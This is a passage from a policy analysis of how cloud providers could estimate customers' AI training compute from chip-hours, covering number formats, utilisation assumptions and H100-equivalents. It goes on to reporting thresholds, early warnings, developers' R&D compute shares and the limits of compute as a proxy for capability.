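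The number format affects the estimate because it changes how many operations a chip can perform in an hour. The format does not change how many operations it takes to train a model of a given size on a given amount of text. If a provider assumes 16-bit training but the customer used 8 bits at the same utilisation, an H100 will have performed twice as many operations as the provider estimates.

Unlike most of the errors above, this one makes the estimate too low, so a large run could go unnoticed. The European Commission's guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this approach, reporting that when developers train two models with the same number of operations, one in 32-bit precision and one in 16-bit, the 32-bit model is only marginally better.

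Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, among the evidence that 8-bit training shows promise. Its developer used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Large runs usually last two to four months. At the H100's speeds and 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in two months at 16 bits, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ at 8 bits. Over four months, the totals would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.7 × 10²⁵. The same four months of chip-hours would therefore fall below the EU's threshold if the customer's software trained at 16 bits and above it at 8 bits.

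Halving the number of bits from 16 to 8 doubles the peak speed on the H100 and Blackwell Ultra, but multiplies it by 4.4 on the newer Rubin. Going down to 4 bits doubles Rubin's speed again. Nvidia publishes a separate 4-bit training speed for Rubin, so it evidently expects some customers to train at that precision. A provider that used Rubin's 16-bit speed could underestimate the compute of a 4-bit run by a factor of nearly nine, if utilisation stayed the same.

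Training runs mix number formats. Developers keep some sensitive steps at higher precision, but these involve so few of the operations that an estimate can largely ignore them and use the format of the main matrix multiplications. When several jobs share the hardware in different formats, Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's peak throughput for the smallest format. This may overestimate the total, which they consider acceptable for a rule meant to catch risky models. The same approach would suit a provider that cannot see the format.

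### Assumed and measured compute budgets

Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a provider to estimate a customer's compute budget. A theoretical estimate uses the hardware the customer could access, how long the customer had access, and an assumed utilisation. The provider can calculate this estimate from billing data for every customer. An empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements of what the chips did.

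Several measurements could help convert chip-hours into an estimate of training compute. Chips contain performance counters that record how many instructions they have executed, although reading these counters may require the chip maker's software. The provider can also track how quickly data moves in and out of a chip's memory and how much traffic passes between chips or machines. The traffic helps show which of them worked on the same job. Power draw gives a rougher indication of the compute used. Heim and colleagues add that providers would have to state in their terms of service what data they collect and how they use it.

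Measurement removes the largest unknown, but it doesn't produce the figure a regulator wants, because the counters register every operation on the chip, including recomputation and work that contributed nothing to the final model. In PaLM's case, hardware utilisation was 1.25 times model utilisation, so a provider relying on hardware counts would have overestimated training compute by about 25%. Heim and colleagues therefore treat even the empirical figure as an upper bound on a workload's compute. Current tools also can't separate the utilisation of two jobs that share one GPU. At a scale of 100,000 GPUs, Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every half hour, so they would let companies submit cluster averages instead of logs for every chip.

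A theoretical estimate is an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation is high enough. If the provider assumes 34% and the customer achieves 45%, the customer has performed about a third more operations than estimated. To rule out a run of a certain size with confidence, the provider should assume the highest realistic utilisation and the fastest realistic number format. It needs a separate estimate, with assumptions nearer the middle of the realistic range, to judge how much compute the customer probably used.

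The parameter-based approach is no substitute here, because the provider would need the number of active weights and training tokens, which developers often treat as secret. The provider also can't easily derive the utilisation itself, because the inputs to Nvidia's formula include the batch size, the operations per example and the time per training step, which all come from the customer's software. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based approach for regulation, partly because it reveals less about how a developer trains its models. They suggest taking the harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to the smaller number, when a developer supplies both kinds of figure. A large difference between the two figures would also be a reason to ask questions.

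Another drawback of the hardware-based approach is that it gives a single total for everything that ran on the chips, while the legal definition of training compute covers only some of that work. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data for the model, even for samples it later discards, but can leave out model evaluations and exploratory experiments.

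### H100-equivalents

Analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents because a customer may rent several types of chip at once and most readers find a total in operations hard to interpret. Epoch AI divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's Ironwood is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure. A provider could convert chip-hours in the same way, counting an hour on an Ironwood as about 2.3 H100-equivalent hours.

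Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8 bits because it understands that major labs now use that format widely for training. It says the choice of format rarely matters, since halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. That is true of the H100, Ironwood and Blackwell Ultra, but not of Rubin or Amazon's Trainium3. Trainium3 runs at about 0.7 times the H100's speed at 16 bits but about 1.3 times at 8 bits.

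When converting H100-equivalents back into operations, the ratio and the H100's speed have to refer to the same number format. Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s by Epoch AI's 8-bit definition. Multiplying 8.8 by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second gives about 8.7 PFLOPS, but Rubin's actual peak is 4 PFLOPS at 16 bits and 17.5 at 8 bits.

Epoch AI also calls the unit an imperfect proxy, because it compares theoretical speeds. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents may differ in memory and in the links between chips, and so in the utilisation they can reach. The unit works well for adding up different types of chip and for comparing a customer's total with a limit in the same unit, but the provider still has to assume a utilisation and a number format.

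### How far off a billing-only estimate can be

If the provider knows the chip version and the number format, utilisation is the main source of error. If the provider assumes 40% utilisation and the true value is between 20% and 60%, the customer performed 0.5 to 1.5 times the estimated number of operations. The error is probably smaller for a large, well-run training job on hardware its developer knows well, as it was for Llama 3.1 405B. It can be larger for small jobs, and the small job that ran at 14% utilisation fell below that range.

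If the number format is also unknown, the range widens, mostly at the upper end. A million H100-hours could represent anything from 7 × 10²³ operations (16 bits, 20% utilisation) to 4.3 × 10²⁴ (8 bits, 60% utilisation), a factor of six. Under the same assumptions, a million Rubin-hours could represent 2.9 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a factor of thirteen, or twice that if 4-bit training at 60% utilisation is feasible. For Rubins, asking the customer which format it trains in would therefore narrow the range more than any plausible improvement in the utilisation estimate. An honest answer would bring the range back to a factor of three.

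## Setting the reporting threshold and the early warnings

Once a provider can estimate a customer's compute, it needs a rule for acting on the estimate. The best-known part of such a rule is the threshold, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The same threshold can cover very different customers, depending on which hours the provider counts, over what period and for whom.

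### What the provider counts

The simplest count uses allocated chip-hours, which the provider already bills for. It overstates the work of a customer who reserves a cluster for six months and runs it for four. Counting only busy hours would be fairer, but it relies on activity data, which customers can disguise. An overcount is the safer error for an early warning, and a customer with idle chips can say so when the provider asks.

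A bigger distortion comes from the computing a developer does besides the training run itself. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total compute could be two to four times what the training takes, because development involves repeated refinement. An account that totals 10²⁶ operations may therefore have produced a model trained with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume a similar ratio for the whole industry, with 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 going to training models for release. They add that public estimates vary widely, and one puts the share at 90% for 2024. Raising the account threshold to correct for this would be risky, because a developer that ran its experiments on its own machines and rented chips only for the final run would have an account total close to the training compute.

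A reporting threshold needs to specify the period over which chip-hours are counted, as well as the number of hours. Egan and Heim describe a running total without saying when it should reset. If the total never resets, a customer with 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation passes 10²⁶ operations after about 19 months, even if it only uses them to answer users' questions. The period should be about as long as a training run. Erben and colleagues give two to six months as typical, and Epoch AI estimates that the longest run worth doing is nine months. Over nine months, a customer would need roughly 10,800 H100s at the same utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations.

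A rolling window covering the most recent nine months works better than a calendar year. A customer who started a 146-day run on 20 October would do half of it in each calendar year, and neither year's total would pass the threshold.

The provider also has to decide whose hours to add together. Heim and colleagues treat the legal entity that owns and operates data centres as the provider, rather than each site, so a company with several sites would combine its records. A customer's accounts need to be combined too, since one company may hold many. Egan and Heim propose that providers identify every beneficial owner, which US financial rules define as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. Control seems the better test for combining accounts, because an investor can own a quarter of two rival developers without running either. If a customer sublets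 its chips, Egan and Heim propose that the provider look into who is using them. No choice of threshold solves the harder problem of customers who split their work between providers.

### Signed orders and running totals

A signed order gives the earliest warning if it specifies the total compute, which Egan and Heim expect in many cases. An order for 20,000 H100s for 150 days comes to 72 million chip-hours, or just over 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, so the provider could start its checks before the customer starts using the chips.

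Some customers buy more as they go, so their initial orders don't cover all their use. Egan and Heim therefore also want providers to monitor accumulated use, and to look for contract changes that take a customer over the threshold or purchases larger than the stated project needs. A provider needs triggers for both orders and accumulated use, because an order can overstate use if the customer cancels or leaves chips idle, while a running total can cross the threshold too late to be much help.

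Erben and colleagues studied the same timing question for developers, who must tell the European Commission when they know that a model will pass the EU threshold. They identify six points at which a developer learns more about its compute needs. The first is infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, and the last is the end of the run. They favour notification when the developer commits resources to the final run. Their detailed timeline places this between a few days and two weeks before training starts, though their summary suggests three to four weeks. By then the developer knows its cluster size, expected utilisation, number format and planned duration. A provider's estimate lacks these facts, so the provider would do well to ask for them with the order.

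For customers whose needs are uncertain, Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold without having completed the identity checks, the provider should end its access. In the main text of their paper, the checks begin as a customer approaches the threshold, but in the appendix they begin when the customer reaches it. Starting earlier is more practical, because a provider that waited until the threshold would have to either let an unchecked customer continue or shut down a run that might be months old. The provider could start the checks with the 50% warning and use the 80% warning to set a deadline for finishing them.

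### A customer with 20,000 chips

A customer that rents 20,000 H100s and runs them continuously at 40% utilisation uses 480,000 chip-hours and performs about 6.8 × 10²³ operations a day. It reaches half of 10²⁶ operations on day 73, 80% on day 117 and the full amount on day 146. The table shows the same calculation for 8-bit training and for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip.

| 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation | Operations per day | Day of 50% warning | Day of 80% warning | Day of reaching 10²⁶ | Days from 80% warning to threshold |
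| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | 6.8 × 10²³ | 73 | 117 | 146 | 29 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 37 | 59 | 73 | 15 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 18 | 29 | 36 | 7 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 7 | 8 | Less than 2 |

The last row probably overstates the training speed, but even at half that utilisation the provider would have little more than three days between the second warning and the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵, every figure in the last four columns would be a tenth as large, and the H100 customer training in 16 bits would cross the threshold on day 15.

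The warnings also leave less room for errors in the estimate than they seem to. Suppose the provider assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation on the H100s. If the customer achieves 50%, it crosses the threshold on day 117, the same day as the 80% warning. If it trains in 8 bits, it crosses on day 73, the day of the first warning. The same mistake about number format is worse with Rubins, because the customer would cross on day 8, when the provider's count was only 23% of the threshold and neither warning had gone out. The warnings should therefore use the same high-end assumptions that a provider needs to rule out a run.

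### Tracking the rate of use

When a provider receives a warning at 80% of the threshold, it knows how much compute remains. It also needs to know how many days remain, because checking a customer takes time. It can estimate the number of days by dividing the remaining compute by the customer's daily use.

If the checks take 30 days, the provider should start them when the customer is 30 days from reaching the threshold. The customer training in 16-bit on H100s gets to that point on day 116, close to the 80% warning. The customer training in 16-bit on Rubins gets there on day 6, having used only about 17% of the threshold. If the training on Rubins is in 8-bit, the provider would have to start the checks about three weeks before the customer's first chip-hour.

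Clusters much larger than 20,000 chips are already in use. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Epoch AI has since estimated that a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At the same utilisation, the whole site would reach 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about two days. A monthly billing cycle would therefore be too slow for customers on this scale.

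The rate can also serve as a trigger on its own. The revoked US order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The customer with 20,000 H100s has a fifth of that capacity, so the rule would not have covered it, even though it can reach 10²⁶ operations in under five months. To cover every customer that could reach 10²⁶ operations within nine months at 40% utilisation, the rate threshold would have to be about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

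A rate threshold that low would also catch short bursts of work. A customer that rented the 20,000 H100s for a week would exceed it but perform less than 5% of 10²⁶ operations. The provider can avoid flagging most of these cases by considering the length of the order along with the current rate. A sudden increase also deserves attention. Egan and Heim list signs that might put a customer in a high-risk category, including a request for far more compute than developers typically use for cutting-edge models.

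### Do customers fall into two groups?

Egan and Heim argued that frontier training costs so much more than other work that most customers would either pass the threshold from the outset or never come close. They called this a "bimodal distribution" (one with two peaks). If they are right, the exact threshold hardly matters, and few warnings will go to customers who never cross it.

Nobody outside the providers can test this directly, because the providers keep customers' totals private. The best public evidence is a list of models from Epoch AI, which runs to about mid-2025. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. Only two of those estimates were above 10²⁶: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The other 23 were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, including nine below 2 × 10²⁵. Another 22 models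 were probably below 10²⁵, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they reached it.

Many of these estimates are rough. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases. Errors of that size could move individual models across the threshold, but they would be unlikely to make many models appear close to it if they were really far away.

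The expectation is only slightly more accurate for developers than for models. Twelve developers produced the 33 models, 19 of which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For six of the twelve developers, including Mistral, Nvidia and Inflection, the largest model with an estimate used no more than 2.5 times the threshold.

In a more general test, Kumar and Manning found that models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of the compute used to train notable models in 2023. This supports part of Egan and Heim's reasoning, since a few very large runs dominate the total. But the number of models falls away gradually, with no gap in the middle. In 2023, five models were within a factor of about three of the largest, six more were within a factor of ten, and another six were within a factor of about thirty. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025)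 likewise describes a distribution with a few models at the frontier and many smaller ones.

More recent data also show many mid-sized clusters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026. If Colossus 2 is at least as large as the New Carlisle site, Horinger has the equivalent of 49,000 H100s or more. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, enough to cross the threshold.

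The two-group expectation therefore looks wrong for models and doubtful for customers, but this does limited damage to the scheme. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If those are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, four or five models a year would fall between 50% and 100% of a threshold set in that range. Providers could handle that many unnecessary warnings. The uncertainty of the estimates is a greater concern. A billing-only estimate for H100s can span a factor of six. About a dozen models a year would fall within a band that wide, and a provider could not tell which side of the threshold each one was on.

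### A low threshold or a high one

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each threshold, counting all models released by the end of each year. The table shows their central estimates, with the 90% range for 2028.

| Training compute above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Range for 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
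| 10²⁶ | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9 to 56 |

Epoch AI used a different method and got a similar result for 10²⁶, about 30 models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and cover only notable models, so they probably undercount, especially well below the frontier. There should be fewer customers than models, because a few developers train many of the models. But customers can also cross the threshold through experiments and inference, without training a large model.

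A low threshold catches more of the models that might be dangerous and leaves more room for error in the estimates, but it also covers much smaller organisations. A customer needs about 1,600 H100s to reach 10²⁵ operations in a six-month run at 40% utilisation, and over 16,000 to reach 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues warn that a low threshold could hold back research institutions and small developers, while a high one could leave potentially transformative systems without effective oversight.

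Egan and Heim defended a threshold at GPT-4's level partly by arguing that anyone who crossed it could afford the checks, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. That argument weakens as chips improve. Epoch AI projects that the computing speed a developer can buy per dollar will grow by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so the hardware for the same run would cost less than half as much after three years. Broad coverage can be expensive, as it is in banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on all their financial-crime compliance in 2022.

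### Revising the threshold

The forecasts are a strong reason to revise the threshold regularly. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would cover about 24 models by the end of 2026 and more than three times as many two years later. Chip supply is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the threshold stayed fixed, a regulator without more staff would have less and less time for each case.

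Erben and colleagues advise aiming the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because the lower figure would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggest reviewing it twice a year. Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that has to last six months should allow for compute to double.

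One way to automate this is to tie the threshold to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. This fits Erben and colleagues' target well, but someone has to know the size of the largest run. The largest that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run is now nearer 5 × 10²⁷ and the threshold should be ten times higher. Erben and colleagues also worry that leading developers would choose what to disclose to influence the threshold.

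The main objection to raising the threshold is that training methods keep improving. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a run just below 10²⁶ operations today could match one that took about 3 × 10²⁶ two years ago. A regulator that raised the threshold in step with the frontier would stop checking some models that were more capable than ones it used to check. By this reasoning the threshold should fall. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. They would rely on other rules as capabilities spread. They add that society may adapt to a risk, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

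Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on its purpose. It needs to rise with the frontier if a regulator wants early notice of the most advanced models, and to fall if the regulator wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability. Chip-hour records are better suited to the first purpose because they show which customers use the most compute, but not how efficiently those customers train.

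Frequent changes also make planning harder, because developers plan runs months ahead. If reviews are scheduled, developers could time a run around them. Erben and colleagues still lean towards a permanent expert body that can reassess the threshold at any time, because fixed reviews may be too slow for a sudden technical advance. They suggest that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds to reduce the uncertainty. Only a reduction is a problem for a customer in the middle of a run, since it could bring the job under rules that didn't cover it when the customer signed the order. A regulator could avoid this by applying the threshold in force on the date of the order.

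## What a crossed threshold does and does not show

A customer's running total can pass 10²⁶ operations without any large training run, so crossing that threshold does not show that the customer has trained a frontier model. Even if the customer did carry out a very large run, the resulting model may pose little risk.

### Why the total is an upper bound

A customer's total chip-hours with a provider include those it spends on any training run there, so a total below the threshold rules out a run above the threshold with that provider. A total above the threshold could come from one large run or thousands of small jobs.

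Ruling out a run requires high-end assumptions about chip performance. With 8-bit training at 60% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take at least 23 million H100-hours, so a customer who used fewer did not complete a run of that size with this provider. This conclusion holds only if the provider has combined all the customer's accounts and counted over a period long enough to contain the whole run. It does not rule out training that the customer split between providers.

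At the slow end, an H100 training in 16 bits at 20% utilisation needs 140 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. Between 23 million and 140 million hours, the provider can't be sure that the customer performed that many. Above 140 million, the customer almost certainly did if it kept the chips busy, but the provider can't tell from any number of chip-hours whether those operations belonged to one run.

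The way the customer arranged its chips can tighten the bound on the size of its largest run. A customer that holds 12 separate clusters of 2,000 H100s for nine months uses nearly 160 million chip-hours, well past the threshold. But each cluster accounts for only 13 million, enough for at most 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If no run spanned more than one cluster, the customer did not complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. Providers can rely on that assumption less than they once could, because developers now have software for training across clusters.

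The bound is too loose to be very useful for the largest customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the smallest of the five developers it covers, 615,000. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, OpenAI's chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours and SpaceXAI's in about 57 hours.

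GPT-6 Astra's training run is the largest with a published estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database. OpenAI's chips of late 2025 could have done that much work in eight days at 8-bit precision or sixteen days at 16-bit precision. The run would therefore make up only 3% to 6% of the work those chips could do in a nine-month window.

### What else can fill the hours

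When a company with a popular product crosses the threshold, inference is the obvious alternative explanation to training. A model performs about two operations per active weight for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion active weights would therefore reach 10²⁶ operations through inference alone after 500 trillion tokens.

When a customer runs inference, a count based on billing would reach the threshold much sooner than the actual number of operations would, because inference usually keeps a chip's calculating units less busy than training does. If a provider assumes 40% utilisation and the customer's inference runs at 10%, the provider will count 10²⁶ operations when the customer has performed a quarter of that. Heim and colleagues think technical measurements could help separate inference from training, but billing records alone cannot.

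Experiments are harder to distinguish from a large run because they are also training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists other uses of R&D compute, including the experiments that precede a final run, synthetic data generation, and the training of models that a company never releases. A thousand experiments of 10²³ operations each add up to 10²⁶, although none of them would produce a frontier model.

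Reserved chips appear on the bill even when switched off. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their chip-hours. Its idle category covers spare chips kept ready for hardware failures, time lost to breakdowns, and new racks not yet in service. Its example disclosure puts idle chips at 7% of the total, which is an illustrative figure rather than a measurement.

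The idle share could be much higher at a company that has overestimated demand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers if its own customers left. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that some of these commitments last up to 20 years. But chips are in short supply, so a company with too many would probably sublet them.

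Scientific computing is a plausible explanation for crossing a threshold of 10²⁵ but a less likely one for 10²⁶, which takes ten times as many chips. A count that assumes 16-bit speed would probably also overstate a laboratory's computation, because many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at less than a tenth of that speed. A laboratory can usually explain what it is simulating, so these flags should be among the easiest to resolve.

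A sudden rise in one provider's chip-hour count may not reflect new work. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign its jobs to different chips at different cloud companies. If Anthropic moved its inference from Amazon to Google, Google would see a jump in chip-hours that looked like the start of a large project, while Anthropic's overall use stayed the same.

### How developers divide their compute

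Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that development could use two to four times the compute of the training run itself. Developers had published very little about their spending at the time, but press reports and stock-market filings have since made a better estimate possible. The table combines several of Epoch AI's estimates, including Denain and Wu's, with a figure for 2026 from Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last column shows the share of a company's spending on research and development (R&D) compute that went to the final training runs of all the models it released.

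| Developer and period | Compute for R&D | Compute for serving users | Final runs as a share of R&D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of its compute | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | No estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | No estimate |
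| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Not included | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Not included | 12.3% |

The three companies with a figure for final runs spent four to ten times as much on R&D as on those runs. Egan and Heim's range therefore looks too low, at least for a provider's purposes. They were describing the development of a single system, whereas Denain and Wu include basic research and abandoned models, as a provider's count does. Adding inference widens the gap. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 14 times as much on all its compute as on the final runs of the models it released.

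These ratios compare spending, and Denain and Wu warn that ratios of operations would differ. Research jobs get fewer operations out of each chip-hour than a well-tuned final run because they fail, wait for each other and need debugging. This matters less to a provider that works only from bills, because it multiplies every chip-hour by the same assumed utilisation, so its estimate tracks spending.

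The figures are rough. Epoch AI based its OpenAI estimate on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It also had to guess how many years of research costs OpenAI had spread across its accounts. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would fall to about 12%. The general pattern is more certain than any single percentage because it holds for companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35.

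MiniMax, which rents all its R&D compute from cloud companies, shows how a flag can mislead. At $2 per chip-hour, $141 million of that compute is about 70 million chip-hours. If the chips were H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, a provider assuming 16-bit work at 40% utilisation would count 10²⁶ operations. On the same assumptions, MiniMax's final runs add up to about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, spread over several models. A provider that supplied all of those chips would therefore have flagged MiniMax for a possible run more than four times as large as all its final runs combined.

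That flag would still have led the provider to a company that trains advanced models. Egan and Heim wanted compute records partly so that governments could see which organisations were working at the cutting edge. Heavy use is better evidence of who is developing advanced AI than of what they have trained. At 2024 or 2025 prices, a customer whose bill implies 10²⁶ operations has probably spent tens of millions of dollars or more. Few organisations spend that much on AI chips unless they develop models or serve them on a large scale.

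A developer's total compute use can rise while its largest training run gets smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Over the same period, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. A provider watching the total would have thought that OpenAI's training runs were growing.

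A flag may be more informative about a company that is catching up with the leaders. It can learn from them which methods work, so it should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit this prediction but Z.ai's do not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. If the prediction is right, a flag would be most useful for little-known developers without many users, which a government is also least likely to know about already.

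### From training compute to capability

Now suppose the customer confirms that it trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. The best evidence that this makes the model capable comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In their 2022 work on Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, in which N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

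loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. A developer with ten times the compute could make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger, which would reduce the loss to 1.86. A developer can use the formula to forecast the loss of a run before paying for it, but no one can tell from a loss of 1.86 whether the model can write a computer virus.

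Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, describe the link between compute and risk as a chain of three correlations. More compute tends to lower the loss, a lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Each correlation has exceptions. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of those tasks even larger models improved again. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, especially when a test gives no credit for partly correct answers.

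The last correlation also depends on many factors other than the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI, how well institutions cope with attacks, and whether a given ability helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a model that finds software flaws may reduce risk if defenders get it first.

Supporters of compute thresholds still defend them, largely on practical grounds. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the run begins, but can test its capabilities only once the model exists and count its users only after release. A cloud provider can also check the compute figure without seeing the developer's code. Reducing compute is a poor way to avoid the rules because, for a given design and training method, it also makes the model less capable.

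Cost also supports a high threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million, at what they call an optimistic price of $1.80 per H100-hour. Their estimate is consistent with 8-bit training. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the larger run would cost about $126 million. At either cost, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies and covers organisations that can afford to answer questions. For this purpose, it matters little whether a customer's total chip-hours came from one run or many, since the customer paid for all of them.

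### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

Better training methods gradually reduce the compute that every developer needs to reach a given capability. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a single company get there with less compute of its own. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. The compute that Anthropic used to make Claude's answers good would not appear in MiniMax's chip-hours.

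Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because much of the work is generating answers, which is inference. Dean and Larsen's categories reflect how hard it is to separate training from inference, even with full access to a company's logs. They count the answers a model generates for reinforcement learning as "internal inference", along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents, and separately mark customer conversations that the company later uses in training.

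In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage, and to leave out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also repeat these stages so often that a regulator would have to keep updating its measurements. But they also cited estimates that later stages could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would.

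That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI thought the reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's early reasoning models to work through problems step by step could have used anywhere from 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once the company had learned how to scale up the later stages productively. If those stages keep growing, a rule that ignores them will miss a larger part of what makes a model capable. EU law already counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. A count of chip-hours includes the later stages automatically, although a provider may mistake them for inference.

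Users can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each problem. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 1% of its attempts and can check whether each attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for 300 attempts. The training compute is the same whether a user makes one attempt or 300.

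The capacity for such repeated use is growing faster than raw computing power. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A threshold on training compute can't measure this difference.

Small specialised models fall below a general threshold, so the revoked US order set a lower one, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Reaching that level takes only about 70,000 H100-hours at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. That is 100 chips for a month and costs roughly $140,000. A provider cannot tell from a bill whether a customer trained on DNA or on product reviews, so it would have to question every customer of that size. The lower threshold is useful for telling developers when they must report, but it is a poor way for a provider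 to decide which customers to question.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

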